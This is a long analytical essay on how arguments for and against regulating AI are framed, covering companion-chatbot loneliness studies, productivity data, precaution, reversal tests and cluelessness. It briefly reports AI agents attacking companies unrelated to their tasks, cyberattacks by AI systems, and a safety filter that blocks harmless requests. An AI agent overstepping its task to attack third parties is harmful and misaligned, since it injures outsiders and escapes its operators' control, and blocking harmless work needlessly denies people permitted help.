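A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, published in November 2026, seems to support it. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), a third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness drives people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the pattern.

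People who use AI companions can be lonelier than non-users even if the companions reduce loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the rest try an AI companion, which makes 325 users. If the companions have no effect, 46 percent of users will be lonely, compared with 22 percent of non-users. If the companions help and 30 of the lonely users stop being lonely, the rate among users is still 37 percent, so a survey taken at one moment would make a helpful product look harmful.

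Something else could also cause both loneliness and reliance on AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing is more closely linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. In research on teenagers described by KEYT, feeling like a burden to other people predicted dependence on AI, but loneliness barely did. A teenager with trouble at home might feel lonely and also prefer to confide in an AI, and taking the AI away wouldn't fix the trouble at home.

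In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, which let them see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. According to the summary in Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), people who used chatbots socially became lonelier, and lonely people turned to chatbots more. This is better evidence for the perversity claim than Gallup's survey, but it still isn't an experiment. Folk and Dunn did track major life events that might make someone both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

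The experiments with companions are more favourable. Moen reports that a short session with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Harm that takes many months to develop would not show up in three weeks, so these findings don't contradict the year-long study.

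Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than companionship. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day, and saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI.

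The effect was small, a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. It was still there two weeks after the experiment, but fewer people answered by then. In the one-day group, 26 percent failed to finish, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

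If the finding holds up, it supports a jeopardy argument rather than a perversity argument, because people who ask ChatGPT for recipes aren't trying to feel less lonely. It may matter more than the worry about AI companions, since far more people use AI for practical help. Makers of an assistant could have it sometimes suggest asking a colleague, but a company that earns money from use has little reason to send its users elsewhere.

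### Faster work and the productivity figures

Even if AI speeds up individual workers, something else may cancel the benefit to their employers, which would be a kind of futility. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in records of 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms, including changes to code and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes over time at firms that had adopted the tools with those at firms that hadn't yet.

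The tools made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain showed up in the firms' software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before the firm uses them. Reviewers took longer, left more comments, and sent more of the changes back.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and has time to review 120. AI lets it write 150. Output rises by 20 percent instead of 50, because the reviewers can't keep up. If the AI's changes also take a quarter longer to review, the team can review only 96 a week, fewer than it completed before it had AI. So a bottleneck can produce anything from a smaller benefit to a backfire. Chen and Stratton found a smaller benefit, an offset between 0 and 1.

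Employers could reduce the bottleneck if they trusted the AI's work enough to check less of it, but that may take time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

The gains are even harder to find in national figures. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the construction money goes on imports. These GDP gains come from investing in AI, not from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

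*Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a similar finding by Federal Reserve researchers. Output per hour of work has risen, but total factor productivity, which also accounts for the machines and buildings people work with, has changed little. A country can raise output per hour just by buying more equipment.

These figures are consistent with either a small effect or none. If programming makes up 2 percent of an economy and AI makes it 20 percent more productive, the economy grows by an extra 0.4 percent, which would be very hard to detect if spread over a few years. RAND also points out that GDP largely excludes free services, including chatbots. The claim that AI has had no effect on output is therefore wrong for the software firms and unproven for the economy as a whole. The milder claim that the economy hasn't gained much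 so far is right, as far as anyone can tell.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026 Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 medallists objected to AI companies using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. They conceded that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

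Solving famous problems has been a useful proxy for mathematical insight because a person who solved one usually had to find a new way of thinking about it, which other mathematicians could then learn. A company that wants a solution as proof of its model's ability doesn't need anyone to understand it, so mathematicians could end up with more theorems but less insight.

Many of their colleagues share the concern. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had called in June for action on the use of AI in research. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, complained that industry publicity distorts the public's picture of what mathematicians are trying to do. But these critics also see benefits. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola,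 who chairs the Union's publishing committee, called AI's possibilities as an honest research assistant "fantastic".

One reply is that mathematicians did much of the damage themselves. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always a by-product of the work rather than its main product. On this view, the profession's system of rewards had confused the two long before AI models existed. If universities hire people for the theorems they prove, restraining AI companies will leave that confusion in place. The medallists might answer that a bad incentive does more harm when someone can satisfy it very quickly, and I don't see how to defend the reply against that objection.

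A better reply may be that people can study a proof after a machine has found it. One could check whether they do by seeing if other mathematicians use ideas from AI proofs on new problems. That would show that understanding is spreading, whereas the medallists would be right to worry if mathematicians cited the results and ignored the methods. The loss would also depend on how companies and mathematicians behave. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians "don't have to passively accept" changes from outside.

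### Danger that cannot wait

Both sides also use the reformers' stock arguments. In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They accuse the companies of following an "unlawful path to disaster", and cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and no court has ruled on it.

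This is Hirschman's imminent-danger argument, that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. People who want to race to build AI make it too, but the disaster they fear is China winning. President Trump wants fast development to keep the United States ahead of China. Someone who expects China to win within months will have as little patience for safety tests as the plaintiffs have for another year of new models.

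A serious danger justifies urgent action only if much of the danger would arrive before a better remedy could. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percentage points. Officials can either impose a crude halt now, which would remove 5 points, or wait a year for a better-designed measure that would remove 80 percent of the remaining risk. Waiting removes 7.2 points if 1 point of the risk falls in the coming year, but only 4 if 5 points do. The crude halt removes more risk than waiting when more than 3.75 points fall in that first year.

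So the plaintiffs' case depends heavily on timing, and there is some evidence about that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. That makes it more likely that any danger will come soon, but it doesn't show how great the danger is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

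The cyberattacks are evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, though a hack is far less severe than extinction. A halt ordered by a Californian court would bind only the companies in the suit, so Belrose's worry about work moving elsewhere would apply. The plaintiffs may still be right about the danger, but they need a separate argument for this particular halt.

Faster progress doesn't settle the case for racing either, because it also gives a company less time to notice its mistakes.

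### Good aims that conflict

Safety and innovation often go together, but they sometimes conflict. Politicians and companies like to say that the two go together, as Newsom did when he signed California's law, but the belief that they never conflict is the synergy illusion. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour without making their models less capable. However, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model than its predecessors, because of its safety tests, and Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless requests as well as more attacks.

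Critics of AI can fall for a version of the same illusion, that giving up AI has no downside. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who did without AI for two weeks saw more of their friends and spent no more time working. This doesn't show that they lost nothing, because hours worked are a poor measure of output. Someone who writes four reports a day with AI and three without it may go home at the same time either way.

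The participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who valued it more than that stayed out. METR's second experiment similarly lost the programmers who most wanted to use AI. Experiments that pay people to stop using something tend to understate what the keenest users would lose. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend complete abstention, because AI has benefits.

### Precedents from the computer age

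The most obvious way to claim that history is on one's side is to say that AI is inevitable. A less obvious way is to compare AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that computers had done little for the productivity figures, and the gains arrived in the following decade. People who expect a lot from AI say its gains will also come late.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a version of this view in which productivity follows a J-shaped curve. Firms first spend time and money reorganizing around a new tool, so they seem to gain nothing or even lose. The benefits come later. On this account, the "harvest phase" began in 2025, when American productivity growth roughly doubled.

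The precedent shows that small gains today don't rule out large ones later. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, notes that output per hour grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the 2010s, when it rose about 1.5 percent a year. But a technology that never pays off will also show small gains at first, so we can't tell from the early figures whether AI will pay off.

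The recent figures are less encouraging than the precedent. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the current growth of about 2.5 percent no longer looks like a technology boom once adjusted for hours, or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. It also finds little resemblance to the internet boom. The J-curve may still be right about AI. Its supporters could strengthen their case by showing that productivity is rising first at the firms that reorganized earliest, and that those firms have dealt with bottlenecks like code review.

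## Arguments that would rule out every choice, including doing nothing

Most of the warnings described so far name something that people will do. Developers will leave safety work to their customers, for example, or rivals abroad will carry on with whatever one country stops. A more sweeping argument against intervening needs no such detail:

1. Society is too complex for anyone to foresee all the effects of intervening in it.
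2. Some of the effects that nobody foresees may be very harmful.
3. People shouldn't do anything that may have very harmful effects they can't foresee.
4. So they shouldn't intervene.

The first two premises are true, and Merton's list of reasons why forecasts fail helps to explain why. But they are just as true of not intervening. Officials can't foresee every effect of passing an AI law or of not passing one, and some of the effects may be very harmful in either case. By the third premise, they should do neither. Since they have to do one or the other, that premise can't help them choose.

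One could weaken the third premise, so that the chance of unforeseen harm is a reason against a choice but not a ban on it. The same reason then counts against both choices. Let F stand for the effects of a choice that people can foresee and U for those they can't:

advantage of the law = (F with the law − F without it) + (U with the law − U without it)

The law's unforeseen effects could be terrible, as its opponents say, but so could the unforeseen effects of having no law. Only the difference between them matters, so opponents need to show that the law's unforeseen effects are likely to be worse, which they can't do just by pointing out that society is complex.

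Critics of AI companies can make the same mistake. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of either releasing a new model or withholding it. Anyone who finds the general argument convincing against regulation but not against deployment, or the other way round, must be relying on some other argument.

### The precautionary principle

People who want to regulate a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) distinguished weak versions from strong ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version: when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective measures just because scientists aren't certain. Sunstein thought no reasonable person could object to this, since people buy smoke detectors without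 being sure they will have a fire.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires a government to regulate whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Critics usually object that this would be ruinously expensive, but Sunstein objected that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power prevents nuclear accidents, but the country may burn more coal instead. Lengthy drug trials protect patients from bad drugs, but also keep good drugs from patients who need them. The principle both requires and forbids such measures, since they reduce some risks and create others.

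His most detailed example is a dispute in 2001 about whether to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might have caused as many as 112 deaths a year. But the new limit might have prevented as few as five, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Spending that much may itself kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent, or about 28 a year, and another is one for every $15 million, or about 13 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that some water companies would close and their customers would dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

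Sunstein didn't vouch for these figures, and researchers disagree about how much the cost of regulation contributes to deaths. But the strong principle requires only a plausible risk, and each limit carried one, so the principle ruled out both.

He thought the principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit they have never had, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. An official who worries about an AI system misdiagnosing patients, for instance, may forget the patients who will get no diagnosis without it.

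A defender of the principle could reply that precaution is for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities. Officials could then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein agreed that this is sometimes sensible, though he considered it a different principle and thought that gathering more information was often better. This rule makes the choice clear when only one option could end in catastrophe. People deciding whether to pause AI would still have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, because Belrose believes that a pause could cause one and her opponents believe that carrying on could.

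Sunstein's *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) recommended balancing costs against benefits instead. For the weak principle, his earlier article suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify controls. California's SB 53 roughly fits the middle stage, since it mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

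### Side effects that help

Balancing costs against benefits can still give a biased answer if analysts leave some of them out. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener urged governments to consider the dangers that a safety rule creates as well as the danger it reduces. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz thought this was a good idea, but that its supporters were counting the extra risks a rule created and ignoring other risks it happened to reduce.

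Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also greatly reduced deaths from breathing exhaust fumes, by accident or suicide. Suppose a rule directly prevents 100 deaths, causes 30 through some side effects, and prevents another 40 through others. An analyst who counts only the harmful side effects will credit the rule with saving 70 lives instead of 110.

Graham and Wiener expected helpful side effects to be rarer than harmful ones because well-organized groups press officials to move risks away from them, often onto people who have no say in the decision. They saw no similar force producing benefits for bystanders. If officials noticed that a rule would also help another group, they would probably ask for that group's support in return or trim the rule to remove the free benefit.

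Rascoff and Revesz replied that this covers only risks that move from one group to another, and only those that move because somebody had no say. Even in these cases, a group that wants less risk for itself has no reason to want more for other people. It may prefer a rule with helpful side effects, because the people who benefit could become allies. Officials also have little reason to spend time removing a benefit, and they may be unable to remove it anyway. For example, limiting sulphur dioxide from power stations also tends to reduce greenhouse gases, and it is hard to see how anybody could prevent that reduction while keeping the limit's effect on sulphur dioxide.

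This convincingly answers the claim that helpful side effects must be rarer. It doesn't show that they are as common or as large as harmful ones, because Rascoff and Revesz collected examples without counting how often each kind occurs. The examples do suggest why people might underestimate the helpful kind. Regulators demand prompt reports of a drug's harmful effects, but nobody has to look for its unexpected uses. Companies withdrew thalidomide in 1961 because it caused birth defects, and American regulators didn't approve it for a complication of leprosy until 1998.

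A law that makes companies test whether their models can hack into computers might delay a useful product, but it might also uncover flaws in widely used software, which people could then fix. A critic who mentions only the delay makes the mistake that Rascoff and Revesz describe. So does a critic of AI companions who asks only whether they increase loneliness, and not whether they help people in some other way.

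### What it means to leave AI alone

An opponent of intervention could still win the general argument by giving a reason to trust the status quo. But *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "status quo": the way things are now, and what will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are nearly the same for an old building in good repair, but very different for AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. At that pace, keeping AI as it is today would take a drastic intervention, while not intervening would mean rapid change. People who distrust change therefore have to decide which status quo they want to keep.

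Burke trusted the status quo because he thought institutions that have lasted for generations contain more experience than any reformer has. This distinguishes keeping an old institution from replacing it, because people have already lived with the old one's side effects and know most of them, while those of its replacement are still to come. Dickinson and Chisholm could use this argument to defend relying on the law of fraud and negligence, which courts have applied for centuries, instead of passing new laws for AI.

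AI agents that can break into companies have existed for a very short time. Burke's argument supports the courts, schools and universities that AI may disrupt more than it supports AI, so it could be a reason to slow AI down. It is also a reason not to create a powerful new agency for that purpose. Someone who took Burke seriously might want modest rules that existing institutions can enforce.

A practice's long survival is also weaker evidence in its favor when circumstances change. Bostrom and Ord make this point about evolution. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but it harms them now that sweets are easy to get. Similarly, homework has lasted for generations, but for most of that time pupils couldn't get a computer to write it, so its survival is weaker evidence that it still works.

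Another possible reason for leaving things alone is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, a government whose safety rule delays a medicine has helped to cause the resulting deaths, while a government that leaves AI alone has only allowed any harm an AI system does. Many people accept this distinction in ordinary morality, but it isn't a claim about consequences, so it can't support an argument that was supposed to be about them. Psychologists have also found an omission bias, in which people prefer a larger harm from inaction to a smaller one from action.

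Even if the distinction between causing and allowing harm is sound, it helps opponents of regulation less than they might hope. If a rule would prevent 100 injuries and cause 30, causing an injury would have to be more than three times as bad as allowing one for the rule to be wrong. A government also has a duty to protect people, so it has less excuse than a bystander for allowing harm. And a company that releases a dangerous model is acting, not just allowing harm, so the distinction gives it a strong reason to hold the model back.

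### Choices that nobody can undo

Irreversibility is a better reason for treating two choices differently, because people can learn from a mistake only if they can still correct it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is an 80 percent chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it does 10 units of good, and a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does 30 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 2. Waiting a year loses 1 unit whether or not the model is safe, but the developer then knows which it is and can publish only a safe model, so waiting has an expected value of 7.

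Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model as soon as it proved dangerous, after only 3 units of harm. Releasing it immediately would then be worth 7.4, slightly more than waiting. The danger is equally likely in both cases. Waiting is better in the first case only because the developer can't withdraw the model, and waiting would lose that advantage if nobody learned anything during the year.

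Irreversibility can count for or against intervention, depending on the choice. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within days of its release. Legislators can repeal a law, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act before the duties took effect. But Barnett feared that the institutions needed to enforce a long pause could outlast it, and the death of a patient waiting for a treatment is permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for caution about publishing a dangerous model and a weak reason to oppose a reporting rule. It isn't a general reason to leave AI alone, because rapid development may also involve many irreversible steps.

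### The reversal test

People often prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, about 60 percent chose to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58 percent chose to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the more reliable kind. The groups may have had somewhat different needs, but many other experiments have found similar results.

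Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount is the best. Bostrom and Ord's example was human intelligence. Some philosophers worried that a safe way of making everyone more intelligent would do harm on balance, but hardly any of them wanted to make people less intelligent. They therefore needed to explain why people are already about as intelligent as they should be.

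The test works because a quantity that could have taken many values is unlikely to be at the best one unless something pushed it there.

Suppose a law makes companies test each new model for 30 days before releasing it, and an official opposes both a 40-day period and a 20-day one. The official might have a good reason, such as that testers find most of the flaws in the first month, or that companies have arranged their work around the present period and would find any change expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of changing can justify keeping the status quo, and mention the American reluctance to adopt the metric system. But the risk of unforeseen effects can't alone justify keeping the 30-day period, because it applies equally to lengthening the period, shortening it and leaving it as it is.

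People who oppose both slowing AI down and speeding it up need some reason to think that the present speed is about right. That speed results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, not from anyone's judgment about what is best for society, and it has recently risen a great deal. Someone who thought AI was developing at about the right speed in early 2025 ought to think it too fast now, unless the best speed has risen as well.

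People who consistently want more of something, or consistently want less, pass the test. Someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible passes, as does someone who wants a complete halt, though at least one of them must be wrong. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is also less informative about large changes. A person can reasonably oppose both stopping AI and doubling its speed, since the best speed could easily lie between the two.

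A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the drawbacks of changing. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment that makes people more intelligent. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back to prevent this. People who would leave it out approve of the higher intelligence, so they should have approved of the treatment even if there had been no poison.

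For an AI version, suppose automated research speeds up AI development, and a government responds with compulsory tests that bring it back to its old speed. A few years later the researchers run out of easy improvements, so development falls below its old speed, and the government must decide whether to drop the tests. An official who would keep them must think the slower speed is better, and so already had a reason to support the tests before the automated research began. If an official would drop them instead, they think the old speed was about right and should be able to explain why.

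### When unknown effects cancel out

The general argument against intervention resembles an old problem in moral philosophy. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to consider all of them, including those centuries away. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely clueless about these. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and then delays other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay makes it a different child. That child's whole life, and the lives of its descendants, then result partly from the decision to help.

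Greaves shows that these many accidental effects don't fully cancel out. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and steps forward for heads and back for tails, the steps partly cancel, but the person's typical distance from the starting point keeps growing, in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. Similarly, the accidental effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly add up to far more, for good or ill, than the help itself.

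The expected value of these effects, meaning their average weighted by probability, does cancel. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. The possibility therefore doesn't favor either choice.

A forecast can be worth following even if it only slightly improves the odds of choosing the better option. Suppose a rule's foreseeable effects make it 6 units better than having no rule, while the unforeseen effects of each choice are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from −100 to +100. The rule then has only about a 53 percent chance of turning out better, but choosing it is still right because the unforeseen effects of both choices average zero.

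Lenman rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities they have no reason to rank. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of a half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or a tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle doesn't always apply. It plainly applies to a coin that nobody has examined, and to the dictator too, since every story about helping has an exact counterpart about not helping.

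Some effects have no exact counterpart. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Paying for health care from abroad may also make people less likely to demand it from their own government. These considerations differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them against one another. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks we have no good reason in such cases to assume that the effects cancel, even in expectation.

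The general argument against intervening in AI, that a law might lead to some unspecified disaster, applies equally to having no law. Once somebody names a mechanism, such as a hardware overhang, the argument may no longer apply equally to both choices. Karnofsky and Belrose, for example, expected different reactions from other governments to a partial pause, and people have to judge how likely each reaction is.

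Complex cluelessness doesn't favour inaction either. Suppose that a pause is 3 units better than no pause on one reasonable set of probabilities, and 2 units worse on another, equally reasonable set. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a permissive rule, a choice is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set, so both pausing and not pausing are acceptable. Under a strict rule, a choice is unacceptable if some alternative is better on any reasonable set, so neither is acceptable, which is the same result Sunstein thought the strong precautionary principle would have.

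*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, people know even less about which policies are best, including whether doing nothing is best, so opponents of regulation would gain no advantage.

### Comparing a real choice with an ideal one

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the Nirvana approach to policy, in which people see that the real world falls short of an ideal one and conclude that somebody should change it, without asking whether any available change would be an improvement. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds this mistake in many proposals for regulating AI. People ask for human oversight because AI makes errors, but don't check whether humans would make fewer. They also ask for government control because companies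 care about profit, without checking whether officials have the expertise.

Green's survey of human oversight is good evidence for the first complaint because it found that most people can't do the job oversight policies give them. A footnote in Zhang's article, however, reports the opposite finding. Zhang also objects to making rules without considering their drawbacks. Chinese rules on AI that generates text and images include a standard so strict, in Zhang's view, that it would turn ChatGPT into "'Sorry'GPT", a chatbot that refuses to answer. Another mistake is to hold AI to a standard that people don't meet, as some proposals do by requiring AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than any human decision-maker has to.

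These complaints about badly argued proposals are reasonable, but they don't show that fewer rules would be better. Zhang recommends comparing each proposal with the real status quo, and the case for leaving AI to the market has to pass the same test. Zhang claims that, under enough competition, companies will keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". That may describe an ideal market better than the present one. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests, but the company's agents also attacked companies unrelated to their tasks. Zhang adds that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and want it, which is seldom true of safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

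The case for a measure depends on how much of a risk it would remove and what drawbacks it would have, however old the risk is. Zhang says that the world has always contained bias, misinformation and other risks that people live with, but that isn't enough to reject an intervention. Road deaths were also a long-standing risk when seat belts were introduced, and seat belts still saved lives.

Both sides of the debate about pausing AI development have compared a real option with an ideal one. Some supporters compare the present race with a worldwide pause that every country obeys. Belrose rightly objected that governments were unlikely to achieve this, but she then compared the leaky pause she expected with gradual progress, which AI companies haven't delivered.

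Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the race continues, 12 percent with the leaky pause governments would actually impose, 3 percent with a perfect pause, and 8 percent with ideally gradual progress. The leaky pause would then reduce the risk by 3 percentage points. A supporter who compares the current race with a perfect pause would overestimate the reduction at 12 points, and a critic who compares the leaky pause with ideally gradual progress would wrongly conclude that the pause increases the risk. The figure for a perfect pause is still useful, because it shows that designing the pause better could reduce the risk by at most another 9 points.

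## How to tell a substantive warning from a reflexive one

A warning that a policy will go wrong is reflexive if it would apply equally to almost any action. It is substantive if it gives a mechanism, the conditions under which that mechanism operates, and its likely size. Most real warnings fall somewhere in between, and six questions help to place them:

1. Does the critic say who will react to the measure, and how?
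2. Does the critic estimate how large the reaction will be, or only predict that there will be one?
3. Does the critic say what would show the warning to be false?
4. Does the critic judge the alternative by the same standard?
5. Does the critic suggest a better design, or only inaction?
6. Has the critic changed position when the evidence changed?

The list is a synthesis. Its parts come from several authors, none of whom proposed it as a whole.

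### What the questions can and cannot reveal

The question about who will react comes from Hirschman, who noticed that people react strongly to a policy only if they can easily change the behaviour it concerns. If a critic names the people and the behaviour, others know what to look for. But a detailed story is easy to invent, as Reischauer's memorandum on child support showed.

The size of a reaction matters because it can reduce a measure's benefit without reversing it, as the dispute over car safety rules showed. Sunstein shows how widely effects can vary even among nudges, policies that steer people but leave them free to choose. Changing a default setting sometimes had a massive effect, reminders had modest effects, and some nudges did nothing or the opposite of what their designers wanted. A critic of an untried measure can't be expected to give an exact figure, but should be able to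 say whether the offset is nearer 0.3 or 3 times the intended benefit.

The demand that a warning be falsifiable follows from Sunstein's proposal to test Hirschman's three theses. He hoped researchers would produce a kind of "map" of which effects to expect and when. Unless critics make a prediction in advance, they can fit any result to the warning. If accidents rise after a safety rule, they can say the rule backfired, and if accidents fall, they can say the backfire is still to come. Warnings about one-time events can't be tested directly, but a critic can still name an early sign that should make people doubt the forecast.

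Judging both options by the same standard corrects the mistakes that Sunstein found in the precautionary principle and Demsetz found in the Nirvana approach. The verdicts can still differ, since one option may be much harder to undo.

The question about better designs also comes from Sunstein, who thought the best response to a convincing objection to a nudge is "to nudge better". One of his examples is automatic enrolment in American retirement plans. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that it can reduce total saving, because more workers join but many stay at a default contribution of only 3 percent of pay.

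Suppose that 50 of 100 equally paid workers would join a plan on their own and save 8 percent, an average of 4 percent across all 100. If the employer instead enrols everyone automatically at 3 percent and 90 stay at that rate, the average falls to 2.7 percent. If the employer raises the default to 6 percent and the same 90 stay, the average is 5.4 percent. The perversity argument was right about the 3 percent default, but raising the default solved the problem. Bubb and Pildes went further and preferred compulsory saving.

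If a critic points out a flaw in a proposed intervention but rejects every possible repair, the flaw probably wasn't their main objection. Critics don't have to know how to repair the flaws they find, though, and sometimes the best course is to do nothing.

The last question is whether the critic has ever changed their mind. Sunstein suggests that people often believe in perversity and futility because they want to, which psychologists call desirability bias. Having changed position at least once suggests that a critic responds to evidence. However, a critic may have kept the same position because the evidence always supported it, or switched because the new one pays better. So this question mainly helps people decide how far to trust a critic whose evidence they can't check.

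Any of these questions can become a way to dismiss an opponent. Sunstein had compared a paper by Chater and Loewenstein to Hirschman's reactionaries, and they replied in *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023) that the comparison was "itself a rather striking rhetorical move". They had a point, because a reflexive warning can still be true, even though by itself it gives little reason to expect a particular measure to fail.

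### How large a backfire would have to be

Even a substantive warning may not be a good enough reason to reject a rule. Suppose a rule has a 70 percent chance of preventing 100 injuries and a 30 percent chance of backfiring and causing B extra injuries. On average, it prevents this many:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × B

The result is zero when B is 70 ÷ 0.3, or about 233, so the rule is worthwhile unless the backfire would be more than about 2.3 times as large as the benefit. A critic who persuades people that the rule has a 30 percent chance of backfiring still has to show that the backfire would be that large.

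| Chance that the rule backfires | Extra injuries at which it stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900 |
| 30% | 233 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 43 |

The same threshold can be expressed as an offset, the number of injuries people's reactions add for each one the rule directly prevents. If the rule directly prevents 100 injuries even when it backfires, people's reactions must add 333 to leave 233 more than before, an offset of 3.3. Peltzman estimated an offset of about 1 for car safety rules.

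A trial period can make the rule a much better bet. Suppose its effects are spread evenly over ten years, and legislators check the results after one year and repeal the rule if it is backfiring. A backfire then lasts one year instead of ten, so the break-even point rises from 233 to about 2,333 injuries over the full ten years.

That assumes the legislators always recognize a backfire. If the trial is wrong 20 percent of the time, they will keep some harmful rules and repeal some good ones. The break-even point is then about 683, still nearly three times what it was without a trial.

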